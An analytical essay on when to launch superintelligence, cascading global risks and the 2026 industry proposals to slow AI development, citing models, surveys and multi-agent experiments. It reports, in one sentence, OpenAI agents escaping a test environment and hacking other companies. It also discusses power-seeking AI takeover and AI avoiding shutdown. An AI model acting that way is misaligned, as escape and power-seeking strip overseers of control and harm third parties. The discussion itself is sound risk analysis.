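Another year of waiting costs about 0.2 percentage points. It also lowers the transition risk by about 7% of its current value, which is 0.7 points in the first year but less each year after that. Waiting pays until the two are equal, when the transition risk has fallen to about 2.9%, after some 18 years. (The exact solution is p = λ/(k + λ), where k is the rate at which preparation lowers the risk, here 0.069 a year. It gives 2.8% after 18.3 years.)

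| Years of waiting | Risk from other dangers | Risk of the transition | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 6.9% |
| 18 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 6.3% |
| 30 | 5.8% | 1.3% | 7.0% |
| 50 | 9.5% | 0.3% | 9.8% |
| 100 | 18.1% | 0.01% | 18.1% |

The total risk hardly changes for waits of between 10 and 30 years, so a government that accepted these figures would not need to find the exact best date. But waiting 50 years would be almost as dangerous as not waiting at all.

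The best wait is much more sensitive to the two rates:

| Change to the example | Best wait | Transition risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 years | 2.8% |
| Other dangers are 0.5% a year | 6 years | 6.7% |
| Other dangers are 1% a year | None | 10% |
| Preparation halves the risk every 2 years | 8 years | 0.6% |
| Preparation halves the risk every 30 years | 10 years | 8.0% |
| Preparation halves the risk every 50 years | None | 10% |

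It makes sense to wait longest when preparation works at a moderate speed, because fast preparation finishes early and very slow preparation isn't worth waiting for.

Preparation could also stall. If it worked as expected for five years and then stopped, the transition risk would stay at 7.1%. Launching at five years would give a total risk of 8.0%, while keeping to the original plan and waiting the full 18 years would give 10.4%, which is worse than launching on the first day. Anyone who plans to wait therefore needs some way to check that the preparation is working.

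The yearly danger is just as uncertain. If we count only natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, and Toby Ord is right that they pose a risk of about one in 10,000 a century, the best wait would be almost 130 years. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book, he thought fast progress in computer hardware undesirable in large part because he judged in 2014 that state risks were low compared with the step risk from AI. The guide also includes an objection based on the "Great Filter", the idea that something prevents almost all life from becoming a civilisation visible across space. If that obstacle lies ahead of us, our present condition may be more dangerous than it looks.

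Binder adds that a government may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. In this example, a government that thinks it has a 1% chance each year of being destroyed in a war will accept a transition risk of up to 12.6%, while humanity as a whole should wait until the risk falls to 2.8%. A published safety technique that lowered the risk from 20% to 12% could persuade that government to launch. This could make the world less safe if other countries would otherwise have used the delay to negotiate a longer wait. Without such a deal, the government in the example would have launched within seven years anyway, at about the same risk.

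Binder's model treats the two dangers as separate, so it leaves out cascades. A war during the wait could close the laboratories working on safety even if it didn't end civilisation, and the wait would then continue without the preparation that justified it.

### What a delay costs and what it buys

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) counts ordinary deaths as a harm of waiting. It considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. Launching it now rather than never would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of everyone dying was below 97%, because a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years.

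The acceptable risk is lower when waiting is possible. In the example above, Bostrom's formula favours a launch as soon as the transition risk is below about 26%, so at 10% the launch would be immediate. Two people could therefore agree on every probability and still differ by 18 years on when to launch, because one counts only existing people and the other also counts everyone who might live later. Bostrom leaves future generations for later work and recommends no particular policy. The mathematician Olle Häggström read the paper as mostly an argument for rushing, and in *Full speed ahead* he called such a position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

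Bostrom's more detailed models favour a late pause over an early one. Before a superintelligence exists, researchers can study only weaker systems. Once they have one, they can probe it under controlled conditions and use it to help with safety research. He therefore expects safety to improve very quickly for weeks or months, fairly quickly for about another year, and then slowly. This strategy, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", depends on whether developers can hold back a finished system when competitors are close behind and whether the system is safe enough to study.

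Delay could also leave the world with an *overhang*, a stock of computing power that developers have not yet used to train AI. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, and governments ban large training runs for six years. When the ban ends, the same budget buys eight times as much. Developers could then skip several generations of AI, and nobody would have had the chance to learn from the weaker systems in between. But the overhang might be smaller than this suggests, because a ban would reduce demand for chips and manufacturers might build fewer. Governments could also limit the jump by lifting the ban in stages.

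Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong, without estimating how likely any of them is. If it came too early and seemed pointless, people might refuse to pause again when it mattered. Development could move to secret projects or to less careful countries. An exemption for national security could shift the work to the military. Enforcing the pause could require a powerful system of control that outlasted its purpose.

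The same is true of the hope that early AI would reduce other dangers. If weaker systems can design vaccines and repair software, people could have much of that protection while they wait for superintelligence. Weaker systems could also make the wait more dangerous. Bostrom mentions new bioweapons, swarms of drones and political disorder, and thinks that if death rates changed suddenly around that time, they would more likely rise. In the waiting example, λ would then be higher just as the transition became possible.

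### Attacks on an AI that does not exist yet

People's expectation of an event can cause harm before the event happens. If a government fears that a rival's AI project will give the rival permanent military superiority, it might go to war while it still can, even if the AI would never have worked.

In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the major powers were already in this position. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it could not survive. A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance through AI would sabotage the project. It might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoiled a training run, then bomb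 the data centres if those failed. Since every state could foresee this, the threat should deter them all from making the attempt. They also recommended steps to keep the threat from escalating, such as building data centres far from cities.

Critics doubt that the analogy with nuclear deterrence holds. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), the forecaster Peter Wildeford argued that AI progress has no equivalent of a missile launch. He wrote that states can't easily tell how close a rival is, haven't agreed how much progress would justify an attack, and can't be sure that sabotage would stop a project for long. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that spies could miss a breakthrough that needed few chips, or mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and cause an unnecessary attack.

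A defender of the idea could reply that a threat doesn't have to be certain to make a government cautious, and that hacking a data centre is far less dangerous than firing a missile. Covert sabotage that delayed a rival by three months might even give everyone time to negotiate, but there is a danger that one side would escalate further.

A simple calculation shows why beliefs matter so much. Let q be the chance that a rival's project succeeds, s the chance that an attack prevents it, L the loss if it succeeds, and C the cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack looks worthwhile when

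q × s × L > C

If L is 100, q is 20% and s is 50%, a government would attack only if C were below 10. If a boastful announcement raised the government's estimate of q to 60%, it would attack if C were below 30, even though the rival's project had not changed. In 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq partly because they believed it still had weapons programmes that had in fact ended.

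Attacks can also hasten what they are meant to prevent. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein's government began a larger, secret effort to build a nuclear weapon. An AI project might likewise respond to sabotage by moving to hidden sites, with less outside scrutiny and less time for safety work.

Slowing AI progress prolongs the race, which raises the total risk of war unless the risk per year falls enough to compensate. Suppose fear of AI adds 2% a year to the chance of a major war while the outcome of the race is in doubt. A two-year race would add about 4% in total, and a six-year race about 11%. But if the slower pace came with an agreement that reduced the fear, and the added risk fell to 0.5% a year, a six-year race would add only about 3%.

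The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen and colleagues, makes the threat part of a plan in which countries delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research, let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and deliberately accept "mutually assured compute destruction". Open research would partly answer Arnold's objection, because governments would know more about each other's progress. They would still have to trust that nobody was running a secret project.

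### When another disaster comes first

An earlier disaster can also delay AI. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips, and a war there could halt much of the industry for years. A deep recession could have a similar but milder effect, since AI companies depend on investors to pay for new data centres.

Such a war would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe in the near future without making AI safer. If the transition to superintelligence occurred at a constant rate of 5% a year, and a war that stopped AI development occurred at 1% a year, the war would come first one time in six. A forecaster who assumed continuous peace when estimating AI risk would miss those cases.

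If the war also stopped preparation, the delay would be worth much less than a planned one of the same length. After ten years, the transition risk in the waiting example would still be 10%, rather than falling to 5%. A war that destroyed chip factories would have the small advantage of not leaving an overhang of computing power.

A limited AI accident might produce a better delay by frightening governments into requiring safety work. Two incidents in 2026 had a somewhat similar effect on the debate about pace, though neither was a disaster.

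### The 2026 proposals on pace

Until recently, most leading AI companies had each decided for themselves how fast to move. *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic asked AI developers, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models began building their own successors. *Recursive self-improvement* means that AI models help to make better models, which then help to make still better ones. Axios reported that Claude was by then writing more than 80% of Anthropic's code. In July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked at least two other companies.

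A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) described it as a request for the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. The signers were not calling for an immediate slowdown. OpenAI endorsed the effort and has since paused some of its own training twice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported the statement on grounds of timing, arguing in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that if governments and companies did not lay the groundwork in advance, they would either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

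Axios called the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company would lose ground by slowing down alone and gain ground by continuing while the others slowed down. The companies therefore have little reason to rely on each other's promises to slow down unless they can check that those promises are being kept.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, democratic governments and companies would agree on limits to the pace of AI development, and democracies would seek an understanding with authoritarian states. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers of stronger models from the weak ones they had. He believes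 an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk, because current models give researchers a great deal to study. His argument applies Bostrom's point about a late pause to systems that already exist.

Some critics objected more to the author than to the idea. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse but questioned whether the industry should police itself, and noted that Amodei's company was winning the race. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wanted regulation but did not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. A leading company may gain from rules that keep its rivals from catching up. That is a good reason for someone else to write the rules, but it does not show that a slower pace would be less safe.

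*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out principles for legislation: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a limit on recursive self-improvement, and control of the overall pace. Under the limit on self-improvement, a company that developed a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the abilities of future models. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

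As an experiment, Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that the company had also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its systems.

A waiting period slows research but doesn't stop it, because the company can keep using its previous model. If a new model would make research 20% faster, a 60-day wait sets progress back by only 10 days. If the new model would make research three times as fast, the same wait sets it back by 40 days. The rule therefore delays progress most when each model is a large improvement on the last, which is also when the process is most likely to get out of control.

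Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added up the effect over successive models and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland also estimated that postponing one training run by six weeks would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Both sets of estimates come from a model built by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so their apparent agreement adds little evidence.

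How much a 126-day delay helps depends on what people do with it. In the earlier example, where preparation halves the transition risk every ten years, the delay would lower that risk from 10% to 9.8%. If current models are as useful to safety researchers as Amodei believes, and the risk halves every year, it would fall to 7.9%. In both cases the extra exposure to other dangers would add less than 0.1 percentage points of risk, so even this short delay would be worthwhile.

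Several critics want AI development to slow down far more. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared it to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop the car. He supposed that six more generations of models might lead to a critical level of ability, in which case waiting 14 days for each generation would total only 84 days. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, called in November for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reported that Christiano thought AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months.

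Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an agreement. If China refused and was determined to race, he would resume research, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead.

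People disagree about how long to delay superintelligence partly because they disagree about which order of events is more dangerous. If the United States were six months ahead of China, it could delay four months and stay ahead, but a five-year delay without an agreement would probably let China build superintelligence first. Someone who thinks the main danger is an authoritarian government with superintelligence will want any delay to be shorter than the lead. Someone who expects humans to lose control of superintelligence no matter who builds it first will care less about the lead and more about how many years everyone waits.

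## Expert estimates and a fitted network of global risks

Arguments about which event should come first have so far relied mostly on invented probabilities. Several groups have asked experts for better ones, and one group also compared the experts' answers with a record of real events.

### Fifty risks over thirteen years

*Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2015) models 50 global risks, including water shortages, bank failures, terrorism and cyberattacks. The risks come from a 2013 World Economic Forum report, which drew on more than 1,000 experts from government, industry and academia. The experts scored each risk from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to occur in the next ten years, and each named up to ten pairs of risks that influenced each other. The model links any two risks that at least one expert paired, which gives 515 links, or 42% of all possible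 pairs.

They then searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to decide whether each risk was active in each month from 2000 to 2012, which gave them 7,800 data points. Their model is a Markov chain with three rates:

- *Spontaneous onset* is the rate at which an inactive risk becomes active by itself.
- *Spread* is the extra rate of onset that comes from each active risk linked to it.
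- *Recovery* is the rate at which an active risk becomes inactive again.

Szymanski and colleagues compare this to house fires in a city. Some fires start inside a house and others spread from a burning neighbour, but the time it takes to rebuild doesn't depend on what happens next door.

Let p be the experts' likelihood score converted to a scale from 0 to 1, so that a score of 3 becomes 0.5. If k of the risks linked to it are active, an inactive risk has a monthly onset rate of

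(α + βk) × (−ln(1 − p))

An active risk ends in any given month with probability (1 − p)^γ. The numbers α, β and γ are the same for every risk, and the values that best fit the records are about 0.0030, 0.0012 and 3.6. A risk with a score of 3 therefore has a 0.21% chance of starting by itself in a given month. Each active neighbour adds about 0.08 percentage points, so three active neighbours more than double the chance. Once active, such a risk lasts about a year on average.

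In long simulations, an average of 13.79 risks were active at a time, compared with 10.75 in a version of the model without links. The links have a much larger effect on how often many risks are active at once. The number of active risks roughly follows a bell curve in both versions, and those curves imply that 20 or more risks are active in about 6% of months with links, compared with about 0.06% without them.

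Cutting every link in the original model would leave fewer than 10.75 active risks. That figure comes from a version without links, which Szymanski and colleagues fitted separately. Because every crisis in that version had to be spontaneous, its fitted rate of spontaneous onset was about two and a half times as high as in the original model.

### How strong is the evidence for links?

Szymanski and colleagues compared the models by calculating how probable the actual records were under each one. They report the logarithm of that probability, so a figure closer to zero means a better fit.

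| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Experts' likelihood scores and links | −415.6 |
| Experts' likelihood scores, no links | −420.1 |
| Same likelihood for every risk, same influence for every pair | −437.1 |

The records are about 90 times as probable under the linked model, given the gap of 4.5 between the first two rows (e^4.5). The improvement is statistically significant at the 1% level, even allowing for the extra parameter. But it is modest compared with the 21.5 points lost by a model that ignores what the experts said about individual risks and pairs, so knowing which risks were likely helped far more than knowing that they were linked.

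The result also depends on few events for a dataset of 7,800 points, because most risks did not change state in most months. A rough calculation from the last row of the table suggests fewer than a hundred changes of state in 13 years, about half of them new crises. Misdating a handful of these could noticeably change the estimated spread.

Some start dates may be wrong, because a risk like "global governance failure" has no agreed beginning. Szymanski and colleagues had to infer the dates from what journalists and scholars had written. During a financial crisis, journalists also write more about government debt and unemployment, so these risks may seem to start together when only the coverage did. The team tested their model by randomly changing the experts' scores, and the average number of active risks moved by no more than 3%. This was a useful check on the scores, but it could not reveal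 errors in the dates.

Two risks with a common cause could also look as if one had triggered the other. For example, a rise in oil prices could lead to both a food shortage and a recession. Similarly, a new hacking tool could make separate cyberattacks look like a cascade.

The links are symmetric, which is a more basic limitation for studying the order of events. If a pandemic can trigger a financial crisis in the model, a financial crisis can also trigger a pandemic. The strength of the effect depends only on how likely the experts thought the second risk was. The model can therefore support the claim that crises cluster, but it provides very little information about which sequences are most dangerous.

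### Why inequality came out on top

Severe income disparity was active 90% of the time in the simulations and triggered the most other risks. The next most active risks were chronic government deficits, at 68%, and rising greenhouse gas emissions, at 64%. Cyberattacks were fairly likely to start by themselves but triggered few other risks.

Much of this ranking follows from how the model works. A risk with a high likelihood score starts more often, is more easily triggered by other risks, and lasts longer. With a score of 3 it lasts about a year, but with a score of 4.2 it lasts about 25 years, which gives it far more time to affect its neighbours. This helps explain why the five risks that triggered the most others matched the five with the highest likelihood scores in all but fifth place.

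The same assumption produces some very long cascades. Szymanski and colleagues started simulations with a single active risk and switched off spontaneous onset, so every later crisis had to be triggered by another active risk. A cascade that began with a water supply crisis had more than a 1% chance of lasting over eight centuries. Thirteen years of records can't support a forecast that long. The long cascades mostly show that chronic conditions such as inequality and emissions, once active, keep reactivating each other in the model.

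Szymanski and colleagues also tested whether active neighbouring risks slowed or sped up recovery, and the best fit was no effect. This is at most weak evidence against the idea that one disaster delays recovery from the next. The records contain perhaps 40 recoveries and list each risk only as active or inactive, so a country recovering at half its normal speed would look the same as any other.

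Advanced AI was not among the 50 risks. The closest were cyberattacks, digital misinformation and the failure of critical systems. The records contained no information about how an AI system that escaped human control would affect the other risks, or how quickly people could recover.

### What the experts had already counted

The model can be used to check whether the experts' estimates already included crises triggered by other crises. Taken at face value, a score of 3 means a risk has a 50% chance of occurring within ten years. Without links between risks, the model fits almost as well with that figure as with the best alternative. Adding links lowers the same risk's ten-year chance of starting on its own to 22%, and spread from other risks accounts for the rest.

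So the experts' scores seem to reflect the total chance of each crisis, including the chance that another crisis triggers it. Adding an allowance for cascades to these scores would therefore count that chance twice.

Szymanski and colleagues are too generous in calling the match between scores and records a "nearly perfect forecast". The experts were scoring the ten years after 2012, but the records cover the 13 years before. The experts already knew about the 2008 financial crisis, and may have based their scores on how often such events had recently happened. A better test would compare the 2013 scores with events from 2013 to 2022.

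The finding may not apply to AI for a similar reason. An expert on water shortages has seen many of them, including some caused by wars or economic collapse, and can unconsciously include those cases in an estimate. Because there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from, an expert on them has to imagine the causes and may not think of a war that leads to a careless AI race.

### How much a longer record would help

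Members of the same group later asked how precisely such rates can be estimated (Lin, Moussawi and colleagues, 2017, *Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model*). They simulated a history of fires in an imaginary city of 56 houses, choosing the rates at which fires started, spread and went out. They then tried to recover those rates from the history alone, as they would with real data. They repeated this 50 times for each of seven lengths of history.

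The typical error shrank with the square root of the length of the record, so halving the error took four times as much data. The global records cover 13 years, so halving their error would take 52 years of records. By then the rates would probably have changed, particularly for anything involving AI. Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2018) addressed such changes by tracing how the modelled network develops over time in *Evolution of threats in the global risk network*, but shorter periods contain fewer events from which to estimate each rate.

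The estimated rates of spontaneous onset and spread had larger errors than the others. Both processes set houses on fire, and the record doesn't show which one caused a given fire, so an overestimate of one rate can offset an underestimate of the other. In the city, these errors hardly affected predictions of the total number of fires, so an insurer could still use those predictions. But a government deciding whether to build firebreaks or inspect wiring needs to know how many fires spread from other houses, and the errors make that number less reliable.

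Lin and colleagues repeated the exercise with the global risks, using simulated records of 10 to 80 years, and again found that predictions improved with more data. They conclude that the method is an efficient way to predict cascading catastrophes. However, because the model itself generated the simulated records, the exercise shows only how precise the estimates would be if the model were correct. It could not have revealed that the model was wrong.

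### The newest risk map

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) includes AI, and its links are more informative than the 2013 pairs because they have a direction. Each respondent saw ten risks chosen at random from a list of 33 and, for each one, selected up to five others it was likely to trigger. The 934 people who completed this part did so in August and September 2025, before the AI incidents of 2026.

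Inequality was the most connected risk for the second year running, closely followed by an economic downturn. This agrees with the ranking from the 50-risk model, but both rankings come from surveys by the same organisation, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent studies.

"Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" ranked 30th for severity over two years and 5th over ten years, the largest rise of any risk. The report's map connects it to 13 other risks, including misinformation, cyber insecurity, unemployment, inequality and disruptions to critical infrastructure. The map does not connect it to war, infectious disease, or biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although these are among the most likely ways for an AI problem to kill many people. The report's text does describe military AI systems escalating a crisis in seconds and small groups using AI to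 design bioweapons.

The method may explain the gap. The World Economic Forum left out any link that fewer than 25% of respondents chose, and let them choose only five consequences for each risk. Someone who thought AI would very probably spread misinformation and might start a war would naturally use one of the five choices on misinformation. At most about 280 people saw any one risk, so up to 70 of them could have linked AI to war without the link appearing.

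The links on the map also have no probability or time attached. A link means that many people thought one risk likely to trigger another, whether next week or over 20 years. The map is a reasonable guide to which links to study, but a modeller could not use it to calculate the chance of any sequence of risks.

### Carlsmith's chain of premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, produced one of the best-known estimates for a single sequence involving AI. *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of his 2021 report, explains that he split the path to a catastrophe by 2070 into steps, gave each step a probability assuming the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied the probabilities.

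| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe agents seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until humanity has lost all power | 40% | 5.4% |
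| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

In *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith called his estimate of about 5% "highly-unstable", and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. Raising the probabilities of the first five premises slightly, to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46%, is enough to double the estimate.

The first three premises describe conditions that make a disaster possible. The cascade begins with the fourth, in which AI agents do damage on a large scale (Carlsmith had in mind more than $1 trillion). His figures give a 14% chance that this happens and, if it does, a 40% chance that the problem grows out of control. They also imply an 8% chance that AI agents do this much damage but people contain them, which is more likely than the catastrophe.

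The chain doesn't include the length of time between the events in the fourth and fifth premises. Governments could use that time to restrict AI agents if the first enormous failure came years before a loss of control, but they would have no time to respond if the damage came during the takeover itself. The 40% covers both possibilities, and a forecaster might want to split it in two.

### Does multiplying stages give answers that are too low?

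The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *The Multiple-Stage Fallacy* that this way of estimating tends to make almost anything look unlikely. His example is a political forecast from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year. That doesn't prove the forecast was wrong, since events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen, but the reasoning had several weaknesses.

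Multiplying the probabilities of several stages can make an outcome look too unlikely. People don't adjust enough for the earlier stages. A candidate who has survived four is probably stronger than people first thought, so the fifth should look easier. Some stages may also be unnecessary, because there are other ways to reach the same result. People also avoid extreme probabilities, so each added stage lowers the total too much. If six stages each have a true probability of 80%, the whole chain has a 26% chance, but a cautious forecaster who says 70% for each gets 12%.

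Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* points out that correct probabilities for individual stages can sound overconfident. In late March 2016, prediction markets gave Trump about a 75% chance of winning the Republican nomination. That required roughly an 80% chance of winning enough delegates and, if he did, a 90% chance of getting through the convention. Many people would have thought the 90% overconfident if they had seen it alone.

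Yudkowsky's worst example was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's step-by-step estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people in the hope of reviving them, would work. In his reply, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman agreed that people can misuse the method. Others who defend it note that multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, and that the errors come from the numbers people put in. People also make the opposite mistake of finding a detailed story convincing because each step seems natural. Five steps that are each 90% likely have only a 59% chance of all happening, and at 80% each the chance is about one in three.

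*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that a long list of alternative routes can cause the reverse problem. Suppose there are ten independent ways for AI to cause a disaster, each with a true probability of 1%. The chance that at least one happens is 9.6%. A forecaster who finds 1% too extreme and says 2% for each gets a total of 18%.

*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objects that Carlsmith asks what has to happen for a catastrophe to occur, when one could also ask what has to happen for humanity to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely. That might require, for instance, solving the technical problem, persuading every leading developer to use the solution, and keeping it in use. If each step has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 51%, and the chance of failing to reach safety is 49%. Failing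 to reach safety by 2070 isn't the same as a catastrophe by 2070, so the two estimates can differ. But a forecaster who puts catastrophe at 5% and failure to reach safety at 49% should be able to explain what happens in the other 44% of cases.

For cascades, the objection is strongest when someone treats one chain as the whole danger. Carlsmith's 5% estimate covers power-seeking AI but not, for example, a war over AI or a permanent dictatorship that uses it. If there are many paths to catastrophe, the chance of one detailed path is a poor guide to the total risk, even if the forecaster carefully multiplied the probabilities of its steps.

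### Which early events would change forecasts?

Another approach is to ask people what would change their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute published two studies of this kind in 2024. For *Conditional Trees*, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments. The interviews produced 75 questions about events that would substantially change the participants' views of AI risk.

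Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and how the answer to each question would change that estimate. Questions due to be answered by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting websites. This is a good sign for the interviews, but eight people is a small group, and questions could be nine times as informative and still change the estimate very little.

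For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Josh Rosenberg and colleagues brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. After weeks of discussion, the median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still 20% in the first group and 0.12% in the second. The early finding that would narrow this gap most was whether independent testers conclude before 2030 that an AI model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average. The two groups disagreed much more about how the world generally works, such as how quickly new technology changes society, than about what would happen in the next few years.

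These studies are about evidence, and it is tempting to read them as being about causes. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 5% and thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI agent blacks out a large city before 2030. If the blackout would raise the estimate to 14%, its absence has to lower it to 4%, because the two must average out to today's figure:

0.1 × 14% + 0.9 × 4% = 5%

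The blackout might raise the forecaster's estimate because it would weaken the city's defences against the next attack, which would be a cascade. Or it might only be evidence that AI agents are harder to control than the forecaster had thought. That would not be a cascade, and preventing the blackout would leave the underlying danger unchanged.

To separate the two, the interviewer could ask what the estimate would be if an AI agent tried to cause the blackout and an engineer happened to stop it at the last minute. An answer near 14% would mean the forecaster cared about what the attempt revealed, while one near 4% would mean the damage itself mattered. The first effect can be large. In Carlsmith's figures, an enormous failure by power-seeking AI would raise his original estimate from 5% to 38%, simply because four of the six premises would have come true.

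### Surveys and maps without probabilities

Some researchers think cascades should not be given probabilities at all. Oliver, Doherty and colleagues (2025), in *Appraising cascading systemic risks, 'watchpoints', and interventions*, write that the complexity of such risks "prevents probabilistic assessment" of the conventional kind. They recruited 36 experts to study threats to health in the United Kingdom from air pollution, disease and food insecurity. Over seven workshops, the team and the experts mapped 39 cascades, such as one in which declining soil health leads to food insecurity. They also listed 681 possible interventions and "watchpoints", sources of data that could show whether a cascade has begun.

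The experts still had to score each cascade for likelihood and impact so the team could pick four in each area to study further. Choosing between risks requires some judgement of how likely they are, even if nobody writes it as a percentage. But a watchpoint can be useful without an accurate probability. A government that tracks how many hospitals can still work without their AI systems will notice a decline whether the risk of an outage is 1% or 10%.

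*Scenarios 2075* (Undheim, 2023) reports a Stanford University survey that asked more directly about extinction. The 145 experts sampled did not consider 2075 a relevant date for human extinction, but they were strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond. They were especially worried about technology, most of all AI combined with biotechnology.

This seems to conflict with Carlsmith's estimate of more than 10% by 2070. Part of the difference is that Carlsmith also counts permanent losses of control that people survive. The survey is from 2023, and AI has advanced a lot since then. The concern about AI and biotechnology suggests that these experts expect the two to interact, but it doesn't show whether they expect AI to help someone make a pathogen, or a pandemic to push governments into relying on AI too quickly. Those sequences would need different precautions.

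### A multiplier with the wrong source

People want more estimates of cascade probabilities than are available, and some published ones have little support. The Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, has a table of AI risk cascades that gives a range of probabilities for each step. Multiplying the ranges for the chain from a race between developers to catastrophe gives about 1% to 9%.

The range of 1% to 9% is hard to interpret. The low figure requires every step to be at the bottom of its range, and the high figure requires every step to be at the top. If the errors in the steps were unrelated, both would be improbable. If the same mistaken assumption affected every step, the true figure could easily fall outside the range.

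The wiki also gives a "2-10x" multiplier and credits it to a report that, according to the page, came from a workshop on policing technology. Such a workshop is unlikely to have measured how much AI risks amplify each other. Applying the multiplier to the chain would give anything from 2% to 90%, and would probably count some interactions twice, since the chain already consists of one risk leading to another.

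## Experiments and incidents with AI systems

Few people have measured how often one AI failure leads to another, so forecasters mostly guess. The existing measurements come from small groups of AI agents in laboratories. Several incidents in 2026 add some evidence from outside the laboratory, though most did limited harm.

### Errors that pass between AI agents

Companies often have several AI agents work on a task together, with one agent's output becoming another's input. Researchers can plant an error in one agent and compare the group's work with that of an identical group without the error. Any consistent difference must come from the planted error and not from a common cause, which is hard to rule out in historical cases.

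Jen-tse Huang and colleagues ran such a test in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2025). They tested six existing systems of a few agents each, running mainly on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, on programming, mathematics, translation and text evaluation. In some systems, each agent passed its work to the next. In others, the agents discussed the task as equals, or one agent directed others that also talked among themselves. When one agent made deliberate mistakes, performance fell by 5.5% in the systems with a director, and by 10.5% and 23.7% in the other two arrangements.

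The arrangement seems to have made about a fourfold difference to the damage. But the study covered only six systems and three arrangements, too few to be sure that the arrangement was responsible. It also used GPT-3.5, which is now a very old model.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Yubin Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares 180 combinations of model, task and team structure, using newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Compared with a single agent, teams whose members worked separately amplified errors 17.2 times, while teams with a central coordinator amplified them 4.4 times. The members who worked separately never communicated, so they could not have misled each other. Their mistakes reached the final answer because nobody checked them. A large amplification figure is therefore not always evidence that errors spread from one agent to another.

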